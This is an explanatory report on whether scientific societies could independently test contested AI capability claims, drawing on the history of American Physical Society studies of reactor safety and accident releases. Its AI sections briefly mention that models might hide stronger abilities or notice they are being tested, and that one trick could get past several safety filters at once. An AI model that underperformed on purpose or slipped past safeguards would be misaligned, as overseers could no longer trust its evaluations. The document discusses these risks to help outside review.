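# Can scientific societies check contested claims about AI capabilities? Lessons from past technical studies

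## What is a society study, and which AI claims could one test?

A society study is a technical assessment that a scientific or professional society commissions from a temporary panel of experts, usually on a question that governments and the public are already debating. The American Physical Society (APS), the main membership body for physicists in the United States, has run such studies since the 1970s on subjects including nuclear reactors, energy efficiency and missile defence. Panel members keep their ordinary jobs, work on the question for months or years, publish a report and disband.

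Artificial intelligence now produces similar disputes. The company that builds a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) is usually the first to say what the model can do, and it holds most of the evidence: the model, the versions without safeguards, the test logs and the records of use. It reports its own tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, gives the company's own judgement on whether the model could help someone make a known biological weapon and on the risk that the model itself causes a catastrophe. Outside researchers at METR, a group that tests AI systems, also looked at how far the model could automate AI research. The card's summary covers their work in one sentence, and Anthropic reports that their findings agreed with its own.

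### What sets a society apart

A scientific society spends most of its time on meetings and journals. The APS dates from 1899 and has about 55,000 members in universities, national laboratories and industry, so it can find people who understand a technology without having to sell it. (It also has plenty of members who do have to sell it.)

The closest counterpart to a scientific society is a national academy, a body of scientists elected for their research. In the United States, the academy does most of its advisory work through the National Research Council. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who was a fellow there in 1973–74, suggested a study of reactor safety, but his adviser replied that the subject was "too hot for us", according to an interview in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021). Von Hippel adds that the Council starts very few studies itself and that nearly all are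 requested by some branch of government. Primack, who like von Hippel helped found the APS programme, also writes that APS studies are initiated by scientists rather than agencies. Both men have a stake in that comparison, but a body that waits for requests seems unlikely to take up a question that no agency wants asked.

A government laboratory has the staff and equipment, but it also depends on a funder. In 1971 von Hippel worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which drew half its budget from the Atomic Energy Commission's programme for a new type of reactor. After he and Primack published an article criticising the Commission, a senior Commission official telephoned the laboratory's director to complain, and von Hippel's division head asked whether he planned any more articles like it. An auditor measures a company against a standard that someone else has set, and normally works under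 contract to that company.

Campaign groups choose their questions as freely as a society does, and they can be right. The Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of work by a physicist and an economics student who revealed that the Commission was ignoring its own experts' doubts about emergency cooling. But such a group has a declared aim, and its opponents can discount its findings. When APS members argued over whether to enter public affairs at all, Physics Today (1974) printed one objection that physicists should come to the APS for physics and go elsewhere for politics. The distinction between societies and campaign groups is less clear for individuals. Thomas (2022) noted in *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* that Laura Grego, a co-chair of the society's recent missile-defence study, was on leave from the Union of Concerned Scientists at the time.

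### From charge to publication

The American Physical Society (1978) wrote down its procedure after a few years of practice, and the outline still applies. A study starts with a proposal that covers the goals, the method, the cost and why the APS should do the work instead of another institution. A standing committee, the Panel on Public Affairs, examines the proposal, and the society's elected Council accepts or rejects it. This process produces the charge, a written statement of which questions the study panel should answer and which it should leave alone.

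A study's charge can be very narrow. Minutes of the American Physical Society (2020) record that the physicist Frederick Lamb proposed a study of missile defence to its Panel on Public Affairs in February 2020. The resulting report, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (American Physical Society, 2025), assesses whether American systems could stop one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession, now or within 15 years. The study group wanted questions "narrow enough to be answered with some confidence", so it left out Russia and China, the value of an imperfect defence as a deterrent, and the right level of spending.

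The APS normally puts in only seed money, so a study needs an outside sponsor. In 1974 Council members wanted several agencies to share the cost so that nobody could call the reports captive documents, according to Physics Today's *Panofsky outlines APS advisory role*. The 1978 rules allow sponsors to discuss the scope at the outset but forbid them to review the content, or appear to review it, before the Council has the report. Awkwardly, one measure of the need for a study under the same rules is how much of its cost the prospective users will pay. Costs vary widely. The minutes of the American Physical Society's *Panel on Public Affairs Meeting* (2013) put a short report of about 30 pages at one year and $25,000, and describe a full "APS Study" as longer, more expensive and more staff-intensive.

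The Panel on Public Affairs appoints the chair, with the Council's approval, and then the rest of the study group, which does the analysis and writes the report. Many members should be new to such work, and people from other disciplines and from the bodies that will use the results should join from the start. The group hears briefings from outside experts. According to the American Physical Society's *Reports & Studies*, when a question depends on secret information, the society makes sure some members hold security clearances and can attend classified sessions. It did this for the 1987 study of laser weapons.

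While the group drafts, a separate review committee (the 1978 rules call it a Review Panel) follows the technical work, and at the end it checks the conclusions. The group's members may not brief anyone on the results without the committee's consent. The review committee and the Panel on Public Affairs each advise the Council on whether to release the report, and the Council decides. By approving the report, the Council attests that the study is objective and addresses the important issues, but it relies on its trust in the people involved and does not recheck the calculations. The society then publishes the report publicly, with a short summary for the press.

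These checks can fail. The American Physical Society released Lamb's study early in 2022 and withdrew it that May because the section on intercepting missiles just after launch contained technical errors, according to the society's *Panel on Public Affairs Reports*. The corrected version is dated February 2025.

### How physicists came to do this

The APS studies came out of student politics at Stanford University. In 1969–70 Joel Primack, a graduate student in physics, ran a workshop there with von Hippel's help on how the American government used scientific advice. Primack had asked his supervisor, who sat on the president's science advisory committee, why policy was so poor if the advice was good. The supervisor could not say what the advice had been, because it was secret. Primack and von Hippel collected cases in which such advice had later leaked, and concluded that officials sometimes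 used advisory committees to make political decisions look scientific. Secrecy made this easy, since outsiders could not cite or criticise the advice. President Nixon abolished his science advisory committee in early 1973.

Primack suggested that the APS sponsor summer studies of its own, and in 1973 von Hippel organised a week-long meeting at Los Alamos to pick topics. There Primack and the physicist Freeman Dyson drafted the proposal for a study of reactor safety. Dyson had at first doubted that reactor safety was a problem, but Primack had talked him through it. Primack then led the group that won money from the National Science Foundation. The reactor panel, which reported in 1975, also took money from the Atomic Energy Commission, whose reactor programme was in dispute.

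The society's members had not agreed on what such studies were for. In *The APS and Public Affairs* (1974), published in the newsletter Forum on Physics and Society, Primack argued that the APS should never take a stand on a public issue. He reasoned that public issues depend on values, on which physicists have no special authority, and that if a society took a political position, people would doubt its technical work too. He wanted the society to sort out which technical points were certain and which were not. Wolfgang Panofsky, the APS president that year, replied that technical and political questions could not be kept separate. He wrote that choosing a study's topic and staff already involves political judgement, and that the public needs definite conclusions.

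Barry Casper, who chaired the Forum, proposed committees that would put a list of questions to rival experts and make them answer one another, rather than issue a single verdict. His model was an exchange over missile defence in which Senate staff picked 21 assertions from Panofsky's testimony, the Pentagon commented on each and Panofsky answered. Panofsky thought the exchange had added little to the testimony. A fourth physicist, Charles Schwartz, asked for routine public disclosure of every contributor's jobs, consultancies and affiliations, which the 1978 rules do not require.

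The outcome was closer to Panofsky's view. On 25 October 1974 the Council created the Panel on Public Affairs, with a chair, the incoming vice-president and sixteen other members whom the Council would elect, as Physics Today's *Council establishes Panel on Public Affairs* reported. At its first meeting, the following March, the panel set up a subcommittee to write rules for studies (Physics Today's *POPA takes its first steps* names its members), and the rules of 1978 followed. The panel is easy to confuse with the Forum on Physics and Society. The panel advises the Council, while the Forum answers to its own members and organises debates, as Hafemeister explains in a history of the Forum. Socolow, who chaired the panel in 2010, said in a farewell address that it "has no counterpart in other professional societies". As a departing chair he may have overstated this, but if he was right, a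 society of computer scientists that wanted to run such studies would first have to create a panel like it.

### Three kinds of AI claim

Primack's distinction between technical fact and political judgement is still a useful starting point for AI, even if Panofsky was right that the two cannot be fully separated. A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, or cannot, do a given task at a given level. Positive and negative claims need such different evidence that it is better to consider them separately.

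Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that the company's new model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also reported that the model had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form a computer can check. One success is enough to establish that a model can do something. A panel of physicists could review the black-hole solutions much as a journal's referees would, and a computer has already checked the Fermat proof. The panel would need the company only to explain how much its staff steered the model, how many attempts failed, and when the 30 hours began.

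A claim that a model lacks an ability is harder to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in hacking. A single success would refute this, but any number of failures shows only that these testers, with these methods, did not get the model to do it. The strength of the claim therefore depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, training and repeated tries. A panel would have to ask how long the testers tried, what tools they used, and whether the model might have been holding back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and might notice they are being tested more often than it thinks.

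Some evidence that a model lacks a capability is stronger than a mere failure to find it. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel biological weapon, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had already ruled out Claude Mythos 5.1. A panel can probe a specific, repeatable failure, but it could still report at most that nobody found the capability with a stated amount of effort.

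A risk claim is a statement about the harm a capability could cause, given who has it and what safeguards exist. For example, Anthropic sells one model under two names. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it warned that the model's hacking skills could do serious damage without safeguards. It therefore released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that hand some requests to a weaker model. It gave Mythos 5, which has some of those filters lifted, to a small group of defenders. Both products have the same underlying capabilities, but the risk depends on how well the filters work and whether Anthropic vetted the right people.

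For deliberate misuse, a crude formula shows where the extra assumptions come in:

expected harm = N × s × u × L

Here N is the number of people who try to misuse the model, s is the share who get past the safeguards, u is the amount by which the model raises their chance of success, and L is the damage done by one success. Capability tests mainly help estimate u, which also depends on the attacker. Anthropic defines its lower biological threshold by what the model could do for someone with a basic technical background, and an expert would gain a different amount. Even if the model stays the same, expected harm halves if better filters halve s, and rises tenfold if ten times as many people try to misuse it. In practice, the factors also change together, because an attacker who finds a way past the filters can share it with others.

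Claims about risk from a model's own conduct rest on a different kind of assumption. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The argument in its August report has eight numbered claims. The first, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, is a claim of absence, and a panel could examine it as one. The seventh is that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. No experiment can settle that, but a panel could look for a pathway the company missed, or work out how much the conclusion would change if one of the assumptions were wrong. Similarly, the reactor panel in 1975 was willing to judge the hardware but had no confidence in the calculated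 odds of a major accident.

### Five tests for a panel

Past studies can show whether a society is good at checking contested claims, but a society can do well in some ways and poorly in others. The following chapters therefore use five tests.

- Independence. Could the sponsor, or the body whose claims were in dispute, influence the charge, the membership or the text? A rule against interference counts for something, and what people did under pressure counts for more.
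- Access to data. Did the panel see what it needed, and who decided what it saw? The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency has brushed off outside studies on the ground that their authors lacked classified information, so a gap here can cost a panel its audience even when its physics is sound.
- Technical accuracy. Did the findings hold up against later experiments, accidents or analysis? A forecast that a system will not work within 15 years takes a while to mark.
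- Political reception. Did officials and legislators accept the report, attack it or ignore it? A hostile reception is weak evidence that a panel was wrong.
- Effect on decisions. Did anyone do something different because of the report? This is the hardest to establish. The society's 2013 minutes record that a Senate bill took up every recommendation of one APS report on scarce materials, but a bill is only a proposal for a law. Lamb has argued that an APS study of 2003 helped to turn attention against missile-defence projects that the government later cancelled. He co-chaired that study, and the projects may have had other troubles.

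## What did the physicists' 1975 reactor study find, and what did it change?

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, because the fuel is still radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the emergency core-cooling system has to get fresh water to the core quickly or the fuel will melt. By the early 1970s, no American power reactor had needed this system to prevent a meltdown, so the evidence that it would work came from calculations and small experiments.

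Emergency cooling became more important after 1966, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), written by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the NRC took over regulation in 1975, had relied on the containment, the strong building around the reactor, to hold in whatever escaped from the core. Experts reviewing two large new plants then realised that a melted core might get through the reactor vessel and breach the containment too. An AEC task force endorsed the industry's answer, which was to make emergency cooling so dependable that a core melt was not credible. In January 1972 the AEC opened hearings on how well the cooling systems had to perform, and opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position.

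The AEC also had to overcome alarming earlier estimates of deaths from a reactor accident. A 1957 study put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, and a 1965 update, which the AEC withheld until a lawyer threatened to sue for it in 1973, put it at perhaps 45,000. Neither gave a believable probability. One contractor estimated that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident.

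In March 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who met Rasmussen to plan the study, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The agency's leaders mostly hoped it would reassure the public, while Saul Levine, who managed the project, wanted a tool that regulators could use. Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, which cost several million dollars, and the AEC published their draft in August 1974 as WASH-1400, the *Reactor Safety Study*. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far higher than the one in a million that officials had long assumed, but expected most accidents to do little harm.

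### How fault trees work, and where they go wrong

A core melt was too rare to count, so Rasmussen's team divided the reactor into parts whose failures were common enough to count and then combined the results. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, explain the two diagrams that the team used. An event tree starts with one mishap, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could go right or wrong afterwards. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the smaller failures that could produce it. Every junction is an "and" or an "or". If two open valves sit side by side on a water line, both must close before the flow stops, so an "and" joins them. The arithmetic is simple:

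P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), if A and B are independent

P(A or B) ≈ P(A) + P(B), if both are small

Suppose a reactor has three emergency pumps, any one of which can cool the core, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. That is too rare to measure directly, but engineers could measure each pump's failure rate, since a pump would fail about 100 times in 10,000 tests.

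Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops all three, such as a fire in the tray that carries their cables. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each pump fails for its own reasons with a probability of about 0.009:

P(all three fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

The true chance is one in 1,000, a thousand times the first answer. Tests of single pumps would not reveal the error, because each pump still fails one time in 100. Adding a fourth pump would cut the multiplied figure to one in 100 million but barely change the true chance. People can make the same mistake with layered safeguards on an AI model. If three filters each miss one attack in 100, multiplying suggests that only one in a million will get through, but the real rate will be higher if a single trick gets past all three.

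Rasmussen's team knew about the problem, and the final version of NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) has an appendix on such failures. For some of them, the team calculated a lower limit on the probability by assuming that the parts failed independently and an upper limit by assuming that they always failed together. It then took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). For the three pumps, the limits are one in a million and one in 100, so the mean is one in 10,000, which is ten times too low if the fire is as likely as supposed. When the team applied this method to a reactor's failure to shut down, the upper limit was a million times the lower one. Lewis and colleagues called the practice "most deplorable".

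Shared failures had already occurred. At the Kahl reactor in Germany, all the new relays in the emergency shutdown circuit had the same defect because the maker had not cured their plastic coating properly. On 22 March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Seven of the eleven valves for relieving pressure failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. For a time, the only replacement water came from a pump meant for the control rods. The crew restored the valves in time.

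In the final WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team estimated a one in 300 chance that the fire would have led to a meltdown. The last four valves had stopped working because their shared supply of compressed air ran out, but part of the calculation treated their failure as random, which gave a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next.

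### What the study group found

The APS study group reported five weeks after the fire, and others had questioned the draft before it did. In November 1974, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told the AEC that the risk of an accident in the early 1980s would be over 400 times what Rasmussen's team had predicted (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). In December, the AEC's regulatory staff sent Rasmussen its own task force's comments (AEC, 1974).

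Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the APS group of twelve physicists, chemists and engineers. They worked part-time for a year, and the AEC and the National Science Foundation shared the cost. The members came from universities, national laboratories and companies such as IBM and Xerox, and none listed a reactor manufacturer or an electricity company as an employer. Three senior physicists, Wolfgang Panofsky, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf, formed the review committee. The group presented its results at the society's Washington meeting on 28 April 1975, and Physics Today published the summary that July in *Nuclear reactor safety*.

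The group studied only the safety of light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and were the type then in commercial use in the United States. It left out nuclear waste, the theft of nuclear material and whether the country needed nuclear power.

The study's first conclusion was that its members had found no reason for substantial concern about accidents in the short term. No commercial reactor of this type had yet released a major amount of radioactivity. The members had studied in detail the possible rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core, and judged it unlikely to be an important cause of accidents as long as manufacturers kept up their quality checks. They also thought the emergency shutdown system was highly reliable.

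The group was less sure about emergency cooling. They had no reason to doubt that it would work in most circumstances, but they found no thorough numerical basis for saying how well. The AEC's approximate calculations were meant to be cautious, but the group was not convinced that they always were.

The main planned test was LOFT, a reactor in Idaho with a sixtieth of the power of a commercial plant. Its designers had kept the ratio of volume to power roughly the same as in a large plant, which meant they could not also match the ratio of surface to volume. Both ratios affect how the core cools. The group therefore advised treating LOFT as a check on engineers' understanding, not as proof that emergency cooling would work at full size. Boiling-water reactors, one of the two main commercial designs, had no comparable test. The group suggested cooling systems that would be easier to analyse,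 better computer models, and planning for much larger experiments in case they were needed.

The group did not have the resources to recalculate the probabilities in WASH-1400. It thought fault trees were useful for comparing a reactor's weak points and wanted the government to keep refining them. But based on its members' experience with very unlikely events, it wrote, "we do not now have confidence in the calculated absolute values". The group did not say that the values were too low, so its finding was narrower than the campaigners' factor of 400, and it held up better than most of what either side said at the time.

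The group calculated the harm from a large release, using the same release as the draft and the same basic sources on the biological effects of radiation, but got substantially larger long-term consequences. Much of the difference came from people living where contamination fell below the draft's threshold for evacuation. Each of them would receive a fairly small dose, but there could be a great many of them, and some would develop cancer years later. The group also found a greater loss of land to contamination. Its summary gave no figure for the difference, and the group did not check the draft's estimates of early deaths.

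Operator mistakes seemed to start or worsen at least a few potentially significant incidents every year, so the study group's recommendations included better-designed controls, more automation and more simulator training, especially for accidents. The group also called for research on controlled venting, in which operators deliberately release gas from the containment before the pressure can burst it. More generally, it worried that regulators judged designs almost entirely against a few "highly stylized accidents" and might neglect other kinds.

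### The final report and the 1978 review

The NRC published the final WASH-1400 on 30 October 1975. The agency had received about 90 letters of comment on the draft, and a new appendix gave the replies and the resulting changes. The APS group was one of several serious reviewers, along with the Environmental Protection Agency, the Union of Concerned Scientists and two industry bodies, so it cannot take sole credit for revisions that several of them sought. Before publishing its own report, the group had also heard that Rasmussen's team was considering substantial revisions to the estimates of harm.

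Much of the draft survived. One company that reviewed it counted 45 deficiencies, and 34 of them remained in the final version. The body of the final report systematically worked out delayed cancers, thyroid damage and land contamination. But the executive summary, which far more people read, compared early deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from other causes and called the early deaths simply "fatalities", although reviewers had repeatedly asked for "early fatalities". The summary's main message, as the NRC put it, was that reactor accidents were much less likely than many other accidents with similar consequences. The press release said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. The APS group's finding about long-term harm therefore hardly reached the public version.

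Morris Udall, who chaired the responsible House committee, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC responded by setting up a seven-person review panel, again led by Lewis. Two other members, Robert Budnitz and Frank von Hippel, had also served on the APS study. The NRC chose a mixture of past critics, past defenders and people new to the argument, including one from the electricity industry's research institute and one from the Environmental Protection Agency.

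The panel reported in September 1978, and its view of the probabilities was close to the APS group's. It could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but it was certain that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It found errors in both directions. For example, the team had probably underrated shared failures, but it had also given little credit to operators who improvised well, as they had at Browns Ferry. The panel was not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team claimed. For delayed cancers, it thought most expert opinion would fall within a range reaching five times the final report's figures, and certainly no more than ten times.

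The panel found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it, and said the executive summary described its contents poorly. But the panel judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Von Hippel doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show that the probability of a meltdown was far below the upper limit that operating experience alone could establish.

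Operating experience alone could show little about how likely a core melt was. In February 1979, NRC Chairman Joseph Hendrie told Congress that the safety record supported the agency's approach (Hendrie, 1979, *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Licensed commercial reactors had by then run for about 440 reactor-years. By a standard statistical rule, 440 reactor-years without a core melt can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one in 150 per reactor-year. That limit is more than a hundred times the rate in the draft WASH-1400.

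### How each side used the findings

Both sides could quote Lewis's summary of the APS study. He said there was no substantial short-term concern, but there were also no satisfactory numbers, and the consequences of an accident were likely to be worse than people had thought. The 1978 review was similarly mixed, and it had more immediate effects.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted its findings. In a policy statement that Hendrie (1979) sent to three congressional chairmen, the NRC withdrew any "explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It also said that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. But it supported wider use of risk assessment in its decisions.

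The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff that they could use fault trees to rank possible accidents or compare designs, but could not use WASH-1400's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Staff also had to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on those probabilities. Anyone who asked for a copy of WASH-1400 would receive the Lewis review with it.

The press focused on the retraction. Science News titled its 1979 article *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC*. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* reported that opponents of nuclear energy had received a psychological boost just as the Carter administration was trying to speed up the approval of new plants.

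In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, stressed how much its own earlier reviews agreed with the panel's, but disputed the panel's refusal to say whether the study's risk estimates were too high or too low. EPRI argued that the estimates were most likely quite pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

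The panel dismissed a charge that Rasmussen's team had been dishonest. Daniel Ford, the director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, had accused the team of deliberately avoiding evidence that safety systems were unreliable. His organisation's critique drew on two internal memos in which a member of the team set out two ways to handle records of faulty construction and equipment. One was to collect only favourable evidence, but the team member recommended the other, honest way. The panel made its own inquiries and found only a further memo, which seemed to put that recommendation into practice. It still found it hard to understand how the team could have considered collecting only favourable evidence. Von Hippel dissociated himself from the part of the report that dealt with the charge.

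### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, pumps at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stopped feeding water to the steam generators. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but the valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the flow. About half the core melted.

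The accident happened less than four years after the APS group reported little short-term concern, which looks bad for that conclusion. But the group was referring to the risk of a major release, and the containment held in nearly all the radioactivity. (Another APS study, in 1985, examined how much radioactivity escapes from a damaged core.) The group had also been right about where to look for problems. Emergency cooling failed because operators turned it down, which clearer controls and practice with accidents might have prevented but more experiments on pipes and pumps would not. The reactor lost its water through a stuck valve after a fairly ordinary pump failure, rather than through one of the large pipe breaks that dominated licensing.

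Wellock points out that WASH-1400 had already identified small leaks, human error and shared failures as major contributors to the risk. Its method had found the right weaknesses, even though few people trusted its totals. At one melt per 17,000 reactor-years, the chance of one within the first 440 reactor-years was about one in 40. At four times that rate, the highest EPRI would allow, it was about one in ten. One accident cannot establish the rate, but this one makes EPRI's claim that the figures were quite pessimistic harder to believe.

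The 1978 panel's view of operators held up less well. Its members admitted that none of them was an expert on human error. They suspected that WASH-1400 had overlooked serious operator mistakes in some accidents, but they gave more weight to operators' ability to rescue a plant, which they thought the study had quite likely underrated significantly. Six months later, operators made the accident at Three Mile Island worse.

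Three Mile Island did not test the advice on venting, because the containment never came close to bursting. Other countries acted on the idea before the United States did, including Sweden, which had a filtered vent at its Barsebäck plant by 1985. The NRC waited until after the 2011 Fukushima accident to order many American boiling-water reactors to install vents that would work in a severe accident. Fukushima also supported the group's concern with long-term harm. Nobody there died of acute radiation sickness, but contaminated land kept tens of thousands of people from their homes for years.

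### Did the study cause any of this?

The evidence is mostly against the study having changed operator training. Three years after the APS group asked for better controls and more simulators, the 1978 panel complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators had given enough priority to human error and small leaks. Large reforms to control rooms and training came after Three Mile Island, and the accident is enough to explain them. A direct link between the study and the American orders on venting is also unlikely, because the orders came much later, after Fukushima.

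The study's effect on the research programme is harder to judge, because some of its advice encouraged changes that were already under way. The APS group wanted more work on alternative cooling systems and stronger containments, but it noted that the AEC had already begun to move a little in that direction. It also praised the AEC for becoming more open over the previous two years. Its advice to use fault trees more widely likewise supported something Levine had wanted from the start.

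The best evidence that the APS study had an effect is the NRC's retreat from the WASH-1400 numbers. The APS group had refused to trust the absolute probabilities in April 1975, and the NRC adopted much the same position in January 1979. But the NRC's policy statement does not mention the APS and traces the 1978 review to Udall's letters. The clearest link is that Lewis, Budnitz and von Hippel had spent a year learning the subject on the APS study, so the NRC had three experienced outsiders to call on when it needed a review. Budnitz had become deputy director of the NRC's research office in August 1978, a month before the panel reported. Without the APS study, Congress might still have forced a review, but the NRC would have had fewer independent people ready to carry it out.

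## Does it matter who sits on the panel and who pays?

No rival panel studied the same evidence as the APS group of 1975, so it is hard to tell how much its conclusions depended on who its members were. A better comparison is possible for three American panels that reported between September 1984 and February 1985 on how much radioactive material would escape in a severe reactor accident. They drew on much the same experiments and calculations. The American Nuclear Society (ANS), the professional society of nuclear engineers, set up one of them. Nuclear companies paid for another, the Industry Degraded Core Rulemaking programme (IDCOR). The NRC commissioned the third, an APS study group.

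Engineers call the amount and mix of escaping material the source term. Levi, in *Radionuclide releases from severe accidents at nuclear power plants*, reported that most American regulations still assumed an accident would free all of the core's noble gases (such as xenon), half its iodine and 1 percent of everything else. At Three Mile Island, only about one ten-millionth of the iodine had leaked out. Rosen and Jankowski, in *Reassessing releases*, reported that more than a fifth of the iodine had left the cooling system, but most of that ended up in the basement. The accident made people wonder whether the official figures were too high, but it could not show what would happen if a containment failed, because this one had held.

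Money depended on the answer. Every plant needed an emergency plan for the area within ten miles, and a smaller source term might justify a smaller zone. A dispute over that zone was helping to keep the new Shoreham plant on Long Island closed. The NRC had also been considering whether reactors needed changes to cope with a melted core, which is the "rulemaking" in IDCOR's name.

### Three panels, one body of evidence

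The NRC approached the APS in the summer of 1983. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, led a group of 13, mostly from universities and research institutes. According to *Wilson heads study on accidents at light-water reactors*, they were to review work that the NRC had supported, so the sponsor was paying for a judgement on its own research. No member listed a reactor manufacturer or an electricity company as an employer, but some had other ties to the nuclear field. One had retired from the Savannah River Plant, which made material for nuclear weapons, and another worked in the State Department's office for nuclear technology. Wilson publicly supported nuclear power.

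There is little sign that the NRC shaped the text. An index of the agency's papers, *Final response to FOIA request for documents re severe accident source* (NRC, 1985), shows that the NRC received the summary and conclusions on about 15 February, with a request to keep them confidential until the release on 21 February. That left little time for revisions, though the index cannot rule out earlier conversations. The published version, *Report to The American Physical Society of the study group* (Gutowsky, Spiewak and colleagues, 1985), lists four senior scientists from outside the group, who were probably its review committee.

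| | ANS committee | IDCOR | APS study group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | September 1984 | November 1984 | February 1985 |
| Sponsor | The nuclear engineers' own society | The nuclear industry | The NRC, under contract |
| Members | Chair: William Stratton, retired from Los Alamos | Directors: Tony Buhl and Mario Fontana of Energex, a private firm | 13 people, mostly from universities and research institutes |
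| Charge | Review the state of knowledge, summarise others' results and compare them with WASH-1400 | Analyse severe accidents, and say whether plants need major changes | Judge whether the data, models and use of computer codes are adequate |
| Evidence | Existing studies, plus new calculations by Stone and Webster, an engineering company | Existing research, plus the programme's own models and codes | Existing experiments and codes, mainly NRC-supported |
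| Conclusion | Grounds for cutting WASH-1400's source terms by more than ten times, and perhaps by several powers of ten | Source terms probably much lower; no major changes needed | Many source terms lower, but no general reduction justified |

Stone and Webster had a stake too, since it designed nuclear plants, including Shoreham.

### What they agreed on

All three panels thought that WASH-1400, the 1975 study of reactor risk, had overestimated the releases in many accidents. Levi gives three reasons. The first is that containment buildings were stronger than their designers had assumed. New calculations and tests on scale models suggested that they could withstand about 2.5 to 4 times their design pressure. If one did fail, it would probably leak through a seal or a crack after tens of hours. By then the operators would have had time to act, and much of the airborne material would have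 settled on surfaces inside.

Chemistry also seemed likely to reduce the release. WASH-1400 had treated iodine and caesium as vapours that escaped easily. Newer evidence suggested that in steam most of the iodine would combine with caesium to form caesium iodide, a salt that dissolves in water. The remaining caesium would mostly form a hydroxide that sticks to metal. Material that left the cooling system might still be trapped, for instance in an adjoining building or in the pools of water that some reactors use to condense steam.

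The APS group accepted all of this but cautioned that the pools needed more study. It also thought a steam explosion big enough to break the containment was very unlikely.

### Molten fuel and open valves

The disagreement was about the exceptions. In one sequence that worried Wilson's group, the plant loses all power and its cooling water. The core melts through the bottom of the steel reactor vessel and drops to the concrete floor of the containment. Water from an emergency tank floods in and cools it, but then boils away. The core melts again and starts to eat into the concrete, releasing steam and carbon dioxide. These gases bubble up through the melt and carry out elements, such as lanthanum, that would normally stay in it. Metals in the melt can also turn some of the gas into hydrogen and carbon monoxide, which may convert lanthanum into a form that evaporates more easily. If the containment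 fails at about this time, the lanthanum escapes.

Small amounts matter because lanthanum gives such a large dose. For someone five miles downwind, the APS group calculated that these releases would give the same whole-body dose:

100% of the noble gases = 4% of the iodine = 0.1% of the lanthanum

Suppose better chemistry cuts the estimated iodine release from 40 percent to 0.4 percent, reducing the iodine dose a hundredfold. If 0.1 percent of the lanthanum now escapes too, it adds as much dose as another 4 percent of the iodine. The total dose is then equivalent to a 4.4 percent iodine release, so it has fallen only about ninefold. An analyst who tracked only iodine would miss most of the remaining dose.

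Stratton, who chaired the ANS committee, answered that the melt would have to get hotter than its melting point to release much lanthanum, and he believed earlier estimates of its temperature were too high. He added that other particles in the air might collect the lanthanum and carry it to the floor, and that it would stay inside unless the containment failed. The APS group replied, in effect, that nobody had modelled the temperature well enough to know, and its report called the calculations preliminary.

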